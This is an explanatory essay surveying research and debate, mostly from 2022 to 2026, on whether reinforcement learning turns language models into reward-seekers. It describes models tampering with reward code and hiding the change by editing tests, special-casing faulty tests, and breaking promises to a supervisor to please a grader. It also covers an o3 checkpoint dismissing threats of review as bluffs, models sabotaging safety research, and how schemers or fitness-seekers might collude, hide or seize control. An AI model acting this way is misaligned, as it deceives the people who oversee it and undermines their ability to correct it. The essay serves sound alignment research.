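Researchers could let language models choose between doing a task and getting the reward without doing it, which they could not do with the maze-solving mouse. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic built such a test for *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. In an early task it could earn reward by echoing a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Then they gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward.

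The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those, it also edited tests that might have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials; at the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times. Turner has cited the result as 8 of 33,000 trials, which is too low for all tampering but close to the seven trials in which the model also edited the tests.

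Turner considers this the result he predicted in 2022. He points out that the reward code was clearly broken, which might have tempted the model to change it. The rate is far too low for an agent that reliably prefers reward to the task. But the training raised the rate of tampering from zero, even though none of its tasks had rewarded the model for editing the reward code. The low rate is also hard to interpret, because a model that hardly ever thinks of editing the code would tamper as rarely as one that thinks of it and declines.

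### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

By 2025 language models often cheated on programming tasks. For example, a model that couldn't get a function to pass its tests might write the expected answers into the code. One of Turner's critics wrote that language models do optimize reward, and that this is why Anthropic's Claude hacks its rewards. Many people were asking Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all, and he replied in December 2025.

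Turner repeated his 2024 complaint that "reward hacking", as researchers defined it in 2016, covers both pursuing the reward signal for its own sake and specification gaming. He thought nearly everything people had observed was specification gaming, which his 2022 essay did not address. He admitted that the shared name had almost misled him too, as he had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions were wrong before he remembered what he had predicted.

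*Reward is not the optimization target* does support Turner's defence, since it discusses reward buttons and wireheading at length and says little about badly written tests. But its definition of a reward optimizer is broader than his defence suggests, because the definition depends only on what an agent chooses. Suppose one of the tests for a function is wrong, so that a correct solution fails it and a solution that copies the wrong answer passes without doing the task. A model that reliably chose to copy would seem to meet the definition, unless "the task" means passing the tests. Turner's 2025 distinction is clearer than his 2022 one, but it also makes his prediction harder to refute.

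A model's written reasoning can't easily settle which kind of behaviour it is. Turner gives the example of a model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X", and lists four things this might mean:

- The model is using "reward" loosely, to mean doing well.
- It is imitating texts in which AIs talk about reward.
- It wants reward as a means to some other goal.
- It wants reward for its own sake.

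His 2022 prediction concerned only the last of these. Some researchers have begun to separate the possibilities a little further. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses requests in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders. A second model reads the first model's private reasoning and records separately whether the reasoning mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader's wishes as a reason to comply, and whether it suspects a test. This method can distinguish a passing mention of the grader from a reason to comply, but it can't show whether pleasing the grader is the model's goal or a means to another goal.

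### Honest answers with the wrong reasoning

Turner thinks an experiment from August 2025 supports his account of how reward works. For *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers he mentored gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each came with an incorrect test. One test, for example, gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even by special-casing the solution, that is, writing code that recognizes a particular input and returns whatever the test expects. It then cheated 28% of the time.

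The researchers then generated ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones, and checked many of them by hand, which left 146 examples. They trained the model on these honest answers but removed the instruction to pass the tests. The model then cheated more often on new problems of the same kind. When they left the instruction in place during training, it cheated less.

The reasoning before the answers in the training examples probably taught the model to reason about passing tests without being told to, and a model that does so will sometimes cheat. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. In one example, the model considered a workaround for the faulty tests but then wrote the correct function. Training on the same data also increased cheating in GPT-4o. It reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini,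 which already cheated a lot, but by less than training with the instruction left in.

Turner called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it. One commenter distinguished two versions of that idea. Training might strengthen the reasoning a model writes before a good answer, or the internal computation that produced those words. The experiment mostly tests the first version. An update pushes the network towards whatever change most easily makes the same words more likely, which could involve a different computation from the one that produced them. Turner had made a similar correction to his own essay in November 2022.

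The setup is also unusual, because developers don't normally remove an instruction between generating answers and training on them. The researchers said this setup was almost certainly not why leading models cheat. Their result supports the reinforcement claim more than the prediction that models won't pursue reward. If anything, it casts doubt on that prediction, because training with a grader that never rewards cheating can still strengthen thoughts about how to satisfy the grader.

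### Reasoning about reward in o3

Such thoughts have appeared in ordinary training. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study on training models not to scheme. An appendix gives examples of a version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning about reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) cites them as reward-seeking reasoning that emerged without anyone trying to produce it.

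Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked for its origin and reported their results in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. They examined checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) from a stage when OpenAI was training o3 only to be more capable. They searched the checkpoints' reasoning for *metagaming*, their word for thinking about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. For example, a model given a programming problem might reason about what hidden tests will run after it submits its answer.

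Metagaming increased during this stage on tests of both alignment and ability. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of these tests were in its training. Metagaming also increased on a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend. In another test, the model filled in a private survey and then had to give a copy to a safety board. A late checkpoint wrote that it had to decide what to tell the board "to maximize final reward".

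This shows that models think about reward unprompted, which Turner's 2022 account gave little reason to expect, but those thoughts may not determine what they do. During this stage, the model considered more and more ideas about what the survey test might reward, but it misbehaved on the test about as often at the end as at the beginning. Successful reward hacking in training also remained very rare.

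OpenAI's later safety training had mixed effects. On a test where the model has an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On a test where the model has a reason to underperform deliberately, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to report the log honestly for better reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

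*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) reduces the question to a choice between two numbers. The model is told to give one kind of number, such as an even one, but the prompt also contains a hint that a grader will reward an odd one. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did, even when the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read. It sometimes followed the hint even after they explicitly told it that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning if it did. In some of those cases, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

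That is close to a small-scale version of Turner's choice between reward and the task. It is also ambiguous, because a model given two conflicting signals may try to guess which one the prompt's author meant. The explicit warnings make such guessing less likely to be the full explanation, but they don't rule it out, since the model sometimes reasoned that its developers wanted to see whether it was cunning enough.

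In the discussion of these results, one person thought the late checkpoint was probably close to a model that wants reward in the current episode, because a careful schemer would not reveal itself so easily. Another replied that "we can't tell what it is", arguing that schemers think about reward as often as models that want it for its own sake, and that this model had little to lose by grabbing the reward because nobody had yet trained it to appear aligned. The second writer did not think the model was capable of secretly pursuing a long-term goal, but thought existing tests could not distinguish the two motives.

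### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a prompt states what a grader wants, a model may recognize that it is being tested on whether it cares what the grader wants. One model in such a test chose the users' preference over the grader's because it thought graders would reward that choice. To avoid this problem, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed the model's beliefs before the test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

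The researchers began with harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts and trained copies of the model to predict the text. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops. In another's, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only these preferences, never how AI models behaved, so that the models would have no example to imitate.

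The opposing preferences are essential. In early experiments with documents about one party at a time, a model that read that the grader liked comprehensions might infer that users liked them too, and use them to please the users. Once the documents set the two against each other, the model had to take a side. Let $p_1$ be the share of answers that use comprehensions when the grader supposedly prefers them and the other party prefers loops, and let $p_2$ be the share when the preferences are reversed. The researchers compared the odds of a comprehension in the two cases:

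$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model tends to side with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure generally identified whom each version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The unmodified model already favoured the grader, and the training may not have been enough to overcome that.

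They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from before its safety training. Averaged over fourteen sets of programming tasks, the model's preference for the grader over each of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law grew during training. Its preferences among those three changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

For a more serious conflict, the researchers used a task that the model could finish only with a restricted tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this. The model broke its promise at the following rates:

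| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and 68 for the late one. The right-hand column matters more for Turner's prediction. There, the leadership wanted the task finished, but finishing it conflicted with the grader's wishes, and the late checkpoint usually left it unfinished. The documents may have made honesty more prominent to the model, since the early checkpoint kept its promise more often after reading either set. But that can't explain why the late checkpoint responded so differently to the two sets. The researchers found a similar pattern when they tempted the models to falsify a log.

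Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing test files when Redwood Research trained them on programming problems. This training had increased the effect of the grader's supposed preference for comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, had apparently learned something more general than editing test files.

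The evidence that reward-seeking grows during a real company's training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on twenty million tokens of invented documents might also have changed the models in other ways. The definition of reward-seeking is also broad. It includes a model that pleases a monitor after training as well as one that pursues reward, and it doesn't distinguish between seeking approval as an end and as a means. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reward produces only habits. They show that a model can learn a grader's criteria and adjust its behaviour to meet them, even when those criteria are new.

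Models can take a grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The representation evidently helped the model get reward, though this doesn't establish that reward was its ultimate goal.

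### Reflexes and pursuit

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) argues that much of the bad behaviour people see in everyday use looks more like a reflex than a flexible pursuit of approval. A model trained with graders may learn to make unfinished work look successful. If it were pursuing approval flexibly, it should stop once a user makes clear that this is annoying. According to the post, Claude Opus readily agrees that the user dislikes the behaviour but continues anyway.

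A researcher who had worked on the o3 studies objected that the post discounted growing evidence, citing the experiments with invented documents. The post's author replied that those results were convincing and that models adapt to what they think a grader wants. They still disagreed, mostly about how often this happens outside training and testing. A model could pursue reward when a task resembles its training and rely on old habits elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as behavior that depends on the kind of task, rather than a fixed trait.

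### Does the difference matter for safety?

In a reply to Turner's 2025 defence, one writer agreed that OpenAI's o3 probably wouldn't seize its own reward circuit if it could. The writer thought o3 wanted to "solve the task", but in a sense of "task" that includes tampering with test code and so is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. If models become more determined to solve tasks in this sense, reinforcement learning could become unsafe for much the same reasons as if they wanted reward itself.

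A commenter on *Physics of RL* gave an extreme example. Someone who wants to be healthier rewards an AI according to their heart rate, sleep and step count. An AI that wants reward might wipe out humanity to protect the computer where its reward is stored. An AI that games the specification might force the person to exercise forever and eliminate anyone who could intervene. Only the first is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, but the second would also be disastrous for the person.

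A model that learns to cheat on tests can also start to misbehave in other situations. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in some of the company's real training environments where those methods worked. After it learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time when working on it.

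The remedy they tested was to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. This partly prevents the wider misbehaviour, although the model still earns reward by cheating. The same reward for the same action therefore has different effects depending on how the model understands what it is doing. That supports Turner's claim that reward doesn't define a goal, but it also shows how specification gaming can lead to much worse conduct. The wider misbehaviour isn't inevitable. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of Anthropic's tests on o3 checkpoints, which had rarely succeeded in cheating during training, and found no misbehaviour of this kind.

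Recent incidents also blur the boundary in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer of their evaluation worked.

The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Better tests would help against a model that has learned to exploit bad ones, but less against a model that seeks reward, because that model would pass the better tests too and might behave differently when nobody was grading it.

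### Turner's concessions and forecasts

In December 2025 Turner withdrew one of his arguments from 2022. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to arise early in training to become a system's main goal, but that a system wouldn't have learned about reward by then. The argument fails for language models, which learn about reward in pretraining. Turner said he had been picturing a robot with a reward button when he made it.

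Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. First, training can strengthen thoughts about reward that a pretrained model already has. Second, a model trained on text saying that clever AIs always seek reward may infer that it should act that way. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports related evidence from Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that training on invented documents about misaligned AI makes models behave worse. Third, he thinks giving a language model a chosen goal has turned out to be easier than he expected, and someone could choose reward.

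He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not *spontaneously* produce a reward optimizer. He published two forecasts with criteria for deciding whether he was wrong. The first resolves against him if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication describes a system that meets all of these conditions:

1. When it has a clear choice, it takes more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied contexts.
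2. The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The second forecast requires all this, plus some evidence that the behaviour didn't come from stories about AI. Researchers could reproduce the result in a model that had never read about AI, remove the model's stereotypes about misbehaving AI, or find another credible way to show that reinforcement alone was responsible.

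None of these studies meets the first set of conditions. The model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* changed its reward function only about 0.14% of the time. The late o3 checkpoint often sided with its grader, but mostly by changing its answers rather than interfering with the reward. Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b comes closest. It learned through reinforcement to edit the tests that determined its reward, and it followed the grader's preferences on unrelated matters of style. But its training rewarded the editing directly, and nobody has shown that it makes the same choice in varied contexts.

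The third condition may make it hard to judge whether the forecast came true. A model that writes a misleading report to impress its grader is gaming the specification, but it is also deceiving the process that assigns its reward, and Turner lists such deception as a way of influencing the reward signal.

### An experiment to tell them apart

A decisive experiment would have to separate three things that usually go together in training: doing what the user wants, passing the test and getting the reward. Suppose a model has learned to write code under ordinary reinforcement, and one of the tests for a new function is wrong. The researchers then change its beliefs about where its reward comes from, as Højmark and colleagues did. Three simple kinds of model would behave as follows:

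| What the model believes | Habit of passing tests | Wants reward | Wants to help the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests determine the reward | Copies the wrong answer | Copies the wrong answer | Writes a correct function |
| A careful reviewer determines it and ignores the tests | Copies the wrong answer | Writes a correct function | Writes a correct function |
| A number in an editable file determines it | Copies the wrong answer | Edits the file | Writes a correct function |

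In the first situation, which resembles most reports of reward hacking, researchers can't distinguish the habit from the desire for reward. In the second they can, although a reward-seeker there looks exactly like a helpful model. The third comes closest to Turner's definition, because the model can get the reward without passing the test or doing the task. Researchers would need to repeat it with other kinds of work and other ways of recording reward, since a model might have learned a separate habit of editing files.

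Even a model that edited the file every time might want the reward only to protect some other goal from further training. To check, the researchers could lead it to believe that this was its last episode and that no update, release or later model would depend on the result. A model that wanted reward for its own sake should still edit the file, while one that was protecting another goal would have no reason to. The test works only if the model believes the setup, and the late o3 checkpoint might not, since it suspected that a plain warning of human review was a bluff.

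## 2025 and 2026: models of when training produces reward-seekers

In 2022 Turner gave reasons to doubt that reward would become an agent's main goal, while Christiano gave reasons to expect training to push agents towards that goal. By 2026 some language models seemed to cheat out of habit while others seemed to adapt to whatever they believed a grader wanted, so one answer was unlikely to fit every system. Researchers began to ask which conditions favour reward-seekers, such as how varied the training is and how often the model already thinks about reward.

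### Motives that cause their own selection

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the *behavioral selection model*. It describes a network as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, meaning computations that influence its behavior. A pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that training reinforces. To predict a model's motives, Mallen and Shlegeris ask which patterns would contribute most to their own selection.

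They draw the consequences of a pattern's actions as a causal graph. For a coding agent, the central path runs roughly like this:

$$\text{tests pass} \to \text{high reward} \to \text{influence in deployment} \to \text{long-term power}$$

A pattern has influence in deployment if it still helps to control the model once people are using it. Patterns can aim at different points on this path and all survive training. Mallen's follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three groups:

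- *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that comes just before it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want influence in deployment because it brings long-term power, which they can use for almost any other goal.
- *Kludges* are bundles of narrower drives, such as hard-coding the answers to tests and flattering the user, that together earn a high reward.

If a faulty test passes only code that returns a wrong answer, a reward-seeker returns that answer because doing so earns reward. A schemer returns it to keep training from changing its goal, and a kludge returns it because special-casing tests is one of its habits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests without reasoning about what produces its reward.

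The three kinds of model would behave differently in new situations. Mallen expects a competent reward-seeker to find creative new ways to get reward as they become available, while a kludge adjusted to its training tasks probably couldn't carry out an unprecedented strategy. A schemer might disable its overseers' tools or influence the training of later models.

Since all three can earn the same reward, something other than reward must determine which one training produces. Mallen suggests that training may gradually remove the schemer's extra step of reasoning, which amounts to "seek reward only while it serves my long-term goal". Training never uses the second half of that rule, so the model might lose it and keep seeking reward for its own sake. This is plausible if unused reasoning takes up resources in the network or interferes with its work. If the burden is very small, the reasoning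 could survive for a long time.

Mallen also concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives, which he thinks "might be the dominant cause" of those motives. He compares this to culture, which explains much about what people want that selection in the ancestral environment does not. AIs with better memory and more communication between copies might change one another's motives after training ends.

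### Wanting something close to reward

In a January 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen argued that people who worry about reward-seekers should also worry about other fitness-seekers, because reward is only one of several simple goals that would have served a model well throughout training. He describes three idealized kinds of fitness-seeker, though he expects real models to have messier mixtures of goals.

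A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward in the current training episode. He defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so it can be smaller or larger than one conversation. If a model writes code and then gets a separate reward for honestly reporting its mistakes, the code and the report are different episodes.

A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the return that will reinforce its present action. Suppose the trash robot gets a reward for each of two cans. REINFORCE credits an action taken between the two rewards only with the second, so at that point this kind of agent would not care about losing the first. Language models usually get a single reward at the end, in which case every action has the same return and the two kinds of agent behave identically.

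A *deployment influence seeker* is a pattern that wants to shape the model's behaviour after release, even if this means giving up reward. Some details of training could favour it. For example, PPO often limits the change in an action's probability to about 20% per round of updates. Suppose a guaranteed return of 10 already reaches that limit. A one-in-five chance of 100 has twice the expected return, but training would strengthen the gamble only about a fifth as often. A pattern that wants to stay in the network would therefore refuse a gamble that a return-maximizing pattern would take.

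These goals differ in how easily developers could detect them. Mallen proposes *honest tests*, in which developers give an AI full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated computer system, and truthfully tell it so. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that its developers will then refuse to release it. An influence seeker should instead behave well. But the test works only if the AI believes the offer, and developers who train models on the results may teach them not to believe it.

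They also differ in how they would treat other copies of themselves. If a company uses one copy of a reward-seeker to monitor another, the monitor has no obvious reason to cover up misconduct, because it gets its own reward for reporting it. An influence seeker might keep quiet, since a report could lead the company to withdraw the whole model. An agent that gets its reward after one short task has little time to seize power, while one that treats its entire deployment as a single episode has much more. To seize power, a return-on-the-action seeker would have to get many separately selfish actions to cooperate. Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring, because any action that gained control of the reward could easily reward all the others for their help.

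Mallen's most important warning is that developers who find a reward-seeker and keep training until the visible signs disappear may be selecting for influence seekers, schemers or reward-seekers that hide. A model that passes every test after many rounds of such training is therefore less reassuring than one that passed the first time. Developers could instead refuse to deploy any model with those signs, but then they might lose a race to a less careful company.

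Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* nonetheless argues that most fitness-seekers are safer than schemers, because people can often satisfy them cheaply and because their copies don't share a goal. It describes four ways in which they could still contribute to a catastrophe:

- They might do work that looks good only where people can check it. Safety research is harder to check than research on making AI more capable, so AI labour might speed up the second far more than the first.
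- One copy might acquire an ambitious goal during deployment and spread it to others through shared memory or shared files.
- Another AI or a person could bribe them, since they want so little.
- Very capable ones might take control to make sure that nobody withholds their reward.

The first of these dangers doesn't require anything as coherent as a fitness-seeker. A messy collection of habits for pleasing graders would also produce research that looks better than it is, so the danger remains even if Turner is right about models' goals.

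### When is a general goal worth having?

A commenter on Mallen's January essay thought that reward-seeking, or anything similar, would be likely only if it let the network encode good behaviour more compactly than a kludge of habits does. If the goal is as hard to learn as the habits, it has no advantage over countless other things the network might learn. The commenter also doubted that the goal would be much more compact. If the model can infer from "seek reward" only that it should do well on evaluations, it could store that conclusion directly, without the goal.

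Suppose, for example, that a network needs 20 units of capacity for each task to store the habits that earn reward. A general procedure for pursuing reward takes 300 units, plus 5 more for each task to apply it. The general procedure uses less capacity only if there are more than 20 tasks. If applying it takes 20 units per task, because the model needs the same detailed skills anyway, it never uses less capacity than the habits.

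This is a good objection to assuming that a single goal is automatically simpler. Training could still favor reward-seeking where working out what the grader rewards helps the model on many tasks at once.

### A toy model with one task

*Physics of RL*, a March 2026 post by one of the researchers behind OpenAI and Apollo's study of scheming, puts this competition into equations. It sorts a network's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The expected reward is

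$$\bar r = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network reasons about reward, $s_R$ is its average reward when it does, and $s_L$ is its average reward when it relies on local habits. The *skill gap* is $s_R - s_L$. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and each depends on an adjustable score through a sigmoid function, the two-option version of softmax. Let $z$, $x$ and $y$ be the scores for $p$, $s_R$ and $s_L$. Gradient ascent on expected reward then changes them at these rates:

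$$\dot z = a\,p(1-p)(s_R - s_L)$$

$$\dot x = a_R\,p\,s_R(1-s_R), \qquad \dot y = a_L\,(1-p)\,s_L(1-s_L)$$

The constants $a$, $a_R$ and $a_L$ are *learnabilities*, which set how fast training can change each score. The first equation has the same form as the earlier calculation for Christiano's argument, except that the advantage of reward-seeking, which was fixed there, now shrinks as the local habits improve. The other two equations mean that a skill improves faster the more often the network uses it.

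Suppose the network reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts and scores 0.9 when it does. To keep the example simple, let that score stay fixed. The local habits start at 0.5, and $a$ is 1. How common reward-seeking becomes then depends on how fast the habits improve:

| Learnability of local habits, $a_L$ | Highest share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02% |
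| 1/10 | 1.2% |
| 1/50 | 7% |
| 1/60 | 88% |
| 1/70 | nearly 100% |

In the first row, reward-seeking loses its advantage because the habits reach 0.9 long before it has spread. In the last row, the habits improve so slowly that reward-seeking takes over first. The network then rarely uses them, so they almost stop improving.

Reward-seeking can also win without an early advantage if its skill improves fast enough. Suppose reward-seeking and the habits both start at a skill of 0.5, and the network reasons about reward in 1% of attempts. The habits get 99 times as much practice, so reward-seeking overtakes them only if it is more than 99 times as learnable. That requirement seems demanding. Reasoning about the grader might quickly lead a model to effective strategies, but narrower drives might make the best strategies for a particular task easier to notice.

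### Why varied training changes the result

With several tasks, what a network learns on one can carry over to the others. Suppose there are $N$ similar tasks. Each update to the tendency to reason about reward has a fraction $c$ of its effect on every other task, and each improvement in local habits has a fraction $c_L$. The learnability of the habits, relative to that of the tendency, becomes

$$\frac{a_L}{a}\cdot\frac{1+(N-1)\,c_L}{1+(N-1)\,c}$$

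If reasoning about reward carries over perfectly between tasks and local habits don't carry over at all, this is $a_L/a$ divided by $N$. The rows of the table therefore also describe training on 1, 10, 50, 60 and 70 tasks with $a_L = 1$. A network that would hardly ever think about reward after training on one task would do so almost every time after training on seventy, because it learns to consider the grader from every task but learns each set of habits from only one. With perfect transfer, reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts after about 58 tasks. If only a tenth of the effect carries over, it takes about 575.

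*Physics of RL* finds that the number of tasks required, plotted against the initial probability of reward-seeking, is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. In the example above, with perfect transfer, reaching half of all attempts takes about 6 tasks if the network starts by reasoning about reward 10% of the time, 58 if it starts at 1%, and 572 if it starts at 0.1%. While reward-seeking is rare, training reinforces it only on the few attempts that involve it, so the time it needs to spread is roughly proportional to $1/p$. Adding tasks gives it proportionally more time before the habits catch up, so a starting probability ten times lower requires about ten times as many tasks.

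The post's author also simulated up to 10,000 tasks that differed in difficulty and in similarity to one another, and the boundary was again nearly straight. But the number of tasks at which reward-seeking took over means little, because the author rescaled the distances between tasks to keep that number in a convenient range.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that habits carry over less well than reasoning about reward. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic is useful on many tasks and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. The same is true of reading a question carefully or checking one's work. If such skills carry over just as well, so that $c_L = c$, the fraction in the formula equals $a_L/a$ however many tasks there are. Variety then does not favour reward-seeking. It could even favour honest competence.

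The author lists further assumptions that are probably unrealistic: an attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, a single number represents the tendency towards it, the effects from different tasks add up, and getting better at a task through habit doesn't help the network reason about reward. But a model that has learned to program could surely use that skill while thinking about the tests. The author expects that dropping this last assumption would make reward-seeking more likely. The commenter who gave the arithmetic example also wanted the equations to include a cost for each skill. If reward-seeking depends on local skill anyway, the extra reasoning may be wasted.

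The author thinks checking these assumptions one by one in existing training runs would be hopeless, and proposes small experiments instead. Researchers would first train a language model to reason about reward often enough, and choose tasks where this reasoning helps by a known amount. They could then add tasks and see whether reward-seeking spreads as the equations predict.

### What counts as reasoning about reward?

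Steven Byrnes, who had proposed the example of an AI rewarded for its user's health, asked whether *Physics of RL* was meant to separate an AI that seizes its reward signal from one that forces the user to exercise. The author replied that the intended contrast was instead between taking actions that happen to earn reward and thinking about the grading process in order to satisfy it. An AI that gave sensible fitness advice could be doing either.

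Byrnes replied that this runs two distinctions together. One is whether the AI plans ahead, and the other is whether it treats the grading process as something it can change. His examples fill all four combinations:

| | Treats grading as part of the world it can change | Treats grading as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Plots to seize its reward signal | Plots to force the user to exercise |
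| Doesn't plan ahead | Tampers a little by chance, then more as reward reinforces it | Games the measure a little by chance, then more as reward reinforces it |

Byrnes's criticism is sound, and it limits what the equations can predict. A model that reasons about what hidden tests will check, then writes code to pass them, counts as a reward-seeker in *Physics of RL* even if it would never tamper with the tests. Turner's forecasts concern models that interfere with the reward signal. Training could therefore produce plenty of reward-seeking in the post's sense without contradicting his forecasts.

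### How the starting point affects the result

*Physics of RL* compares different amounts of variety. The research group Geodesic published toy models in 2026 that use a single task and vary how the policy behaves before reinforcement learning begins. In the simplest, a policy can either fail or succeed in one of two ways that earn the same reward. Policy gradient training strengthens each action in proportion to how often the policy takes it, so whichever successful action starts out more common gains more from each round.

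Suppose a coding model starts out solving a task 10% of the time with the aim of helping the user and 5% of the time with the aim of getting reward, and fails otherwise. Once training has reduced failures to 1%, the first motive accounts for about 95% of attempts and the second for 4%. The first motive was twice as common as the second at the start and is now more than twenty times as common, although both motives earned the same reward. If the starting shares had been reversed, the model would have ended up mostly seeking reward.

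Geodesic shows that such runs can look identical throughout training and still lead to different behaviour in new situations. Chance also matters because real training samples a limited number of attempts in each round, so two runs from the same balanced starting point can settle on different solutions depending on what the policy happens to try first.

Starting with good behaviour gives less protection if misbehaviour gets more reward. In Geodesic's next example, an honest attempt succeeds on 80% of tasks, while cheating always gets the reward. A policy that rarely cheats at first may learn the honest solution, but with enough further training it moves to cheating. The earlier formula for two competing habits suggests that, with an advantage of 0.2, cheating takes about 270 average updates to grow from 1% to half of all attempts, and about 2,500 from 0.1%. Suppressing a bad habit before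 reinforcement learning can delay it for a long time, but only a more accurate reward removes the pressure towards it.

Geodesic also suggests why training might weaken scheming. A schemer that behaves well for the wrong reason may occasionally defect and earn less reward, whereas an honest motive would not lead to such defections. Training would then shift influence towards the honest motive, even if it started out much weaker. This helps only if the schemer makes mistakes that reduce its reward, so it is less reassuring for very capable models.

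These are illustrations with three actions, and Geodesic warns that they don't prove language models learn this way. It cites an experiment in which Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) found similar dynamics in language models, but the researchers had deliberately built the mixture of motives into those models.

### Turner's habits and Christiano's general strategy

The single-task calculations support Turner's doubt that an advantage in reward is enough to make reward-seeking dominant. In *Physics of RL*, ordinary habits can catch up in reward before reward-seeking has spread. Geodesic's first example also supports Turner's view that early motives can last. Unlike his argument, it doesn't require the agent to understand its training or avoid anything.

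The calculations with many tasks and Geodesic's cheating example give more support to Christiano's side. If a general strategy carries over across tasks better than the habits it competes with, training on varied tasks can make it dominant even when it starts out rare. If honest work can't earn as much reward as exploiting the grader, a model trained for long enough will find the exploit. Neither result shows that such a model is seeking reward, because a model can also learn to cheat by habit.

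Developers now train language models on a wide range of tasks, and the models already have a concept of graders when this training starts. Both facts bring training closer to the conditions in which *Physics of RL* predicts reward-seeking. The trash robot of 2022 was at the opposite extreme, with one task and no concept of reward. But the prediction also depends on whether reasoning about graders carries over between tasks better than ordinary skill does, and neither set of toy models measures that in a real system.
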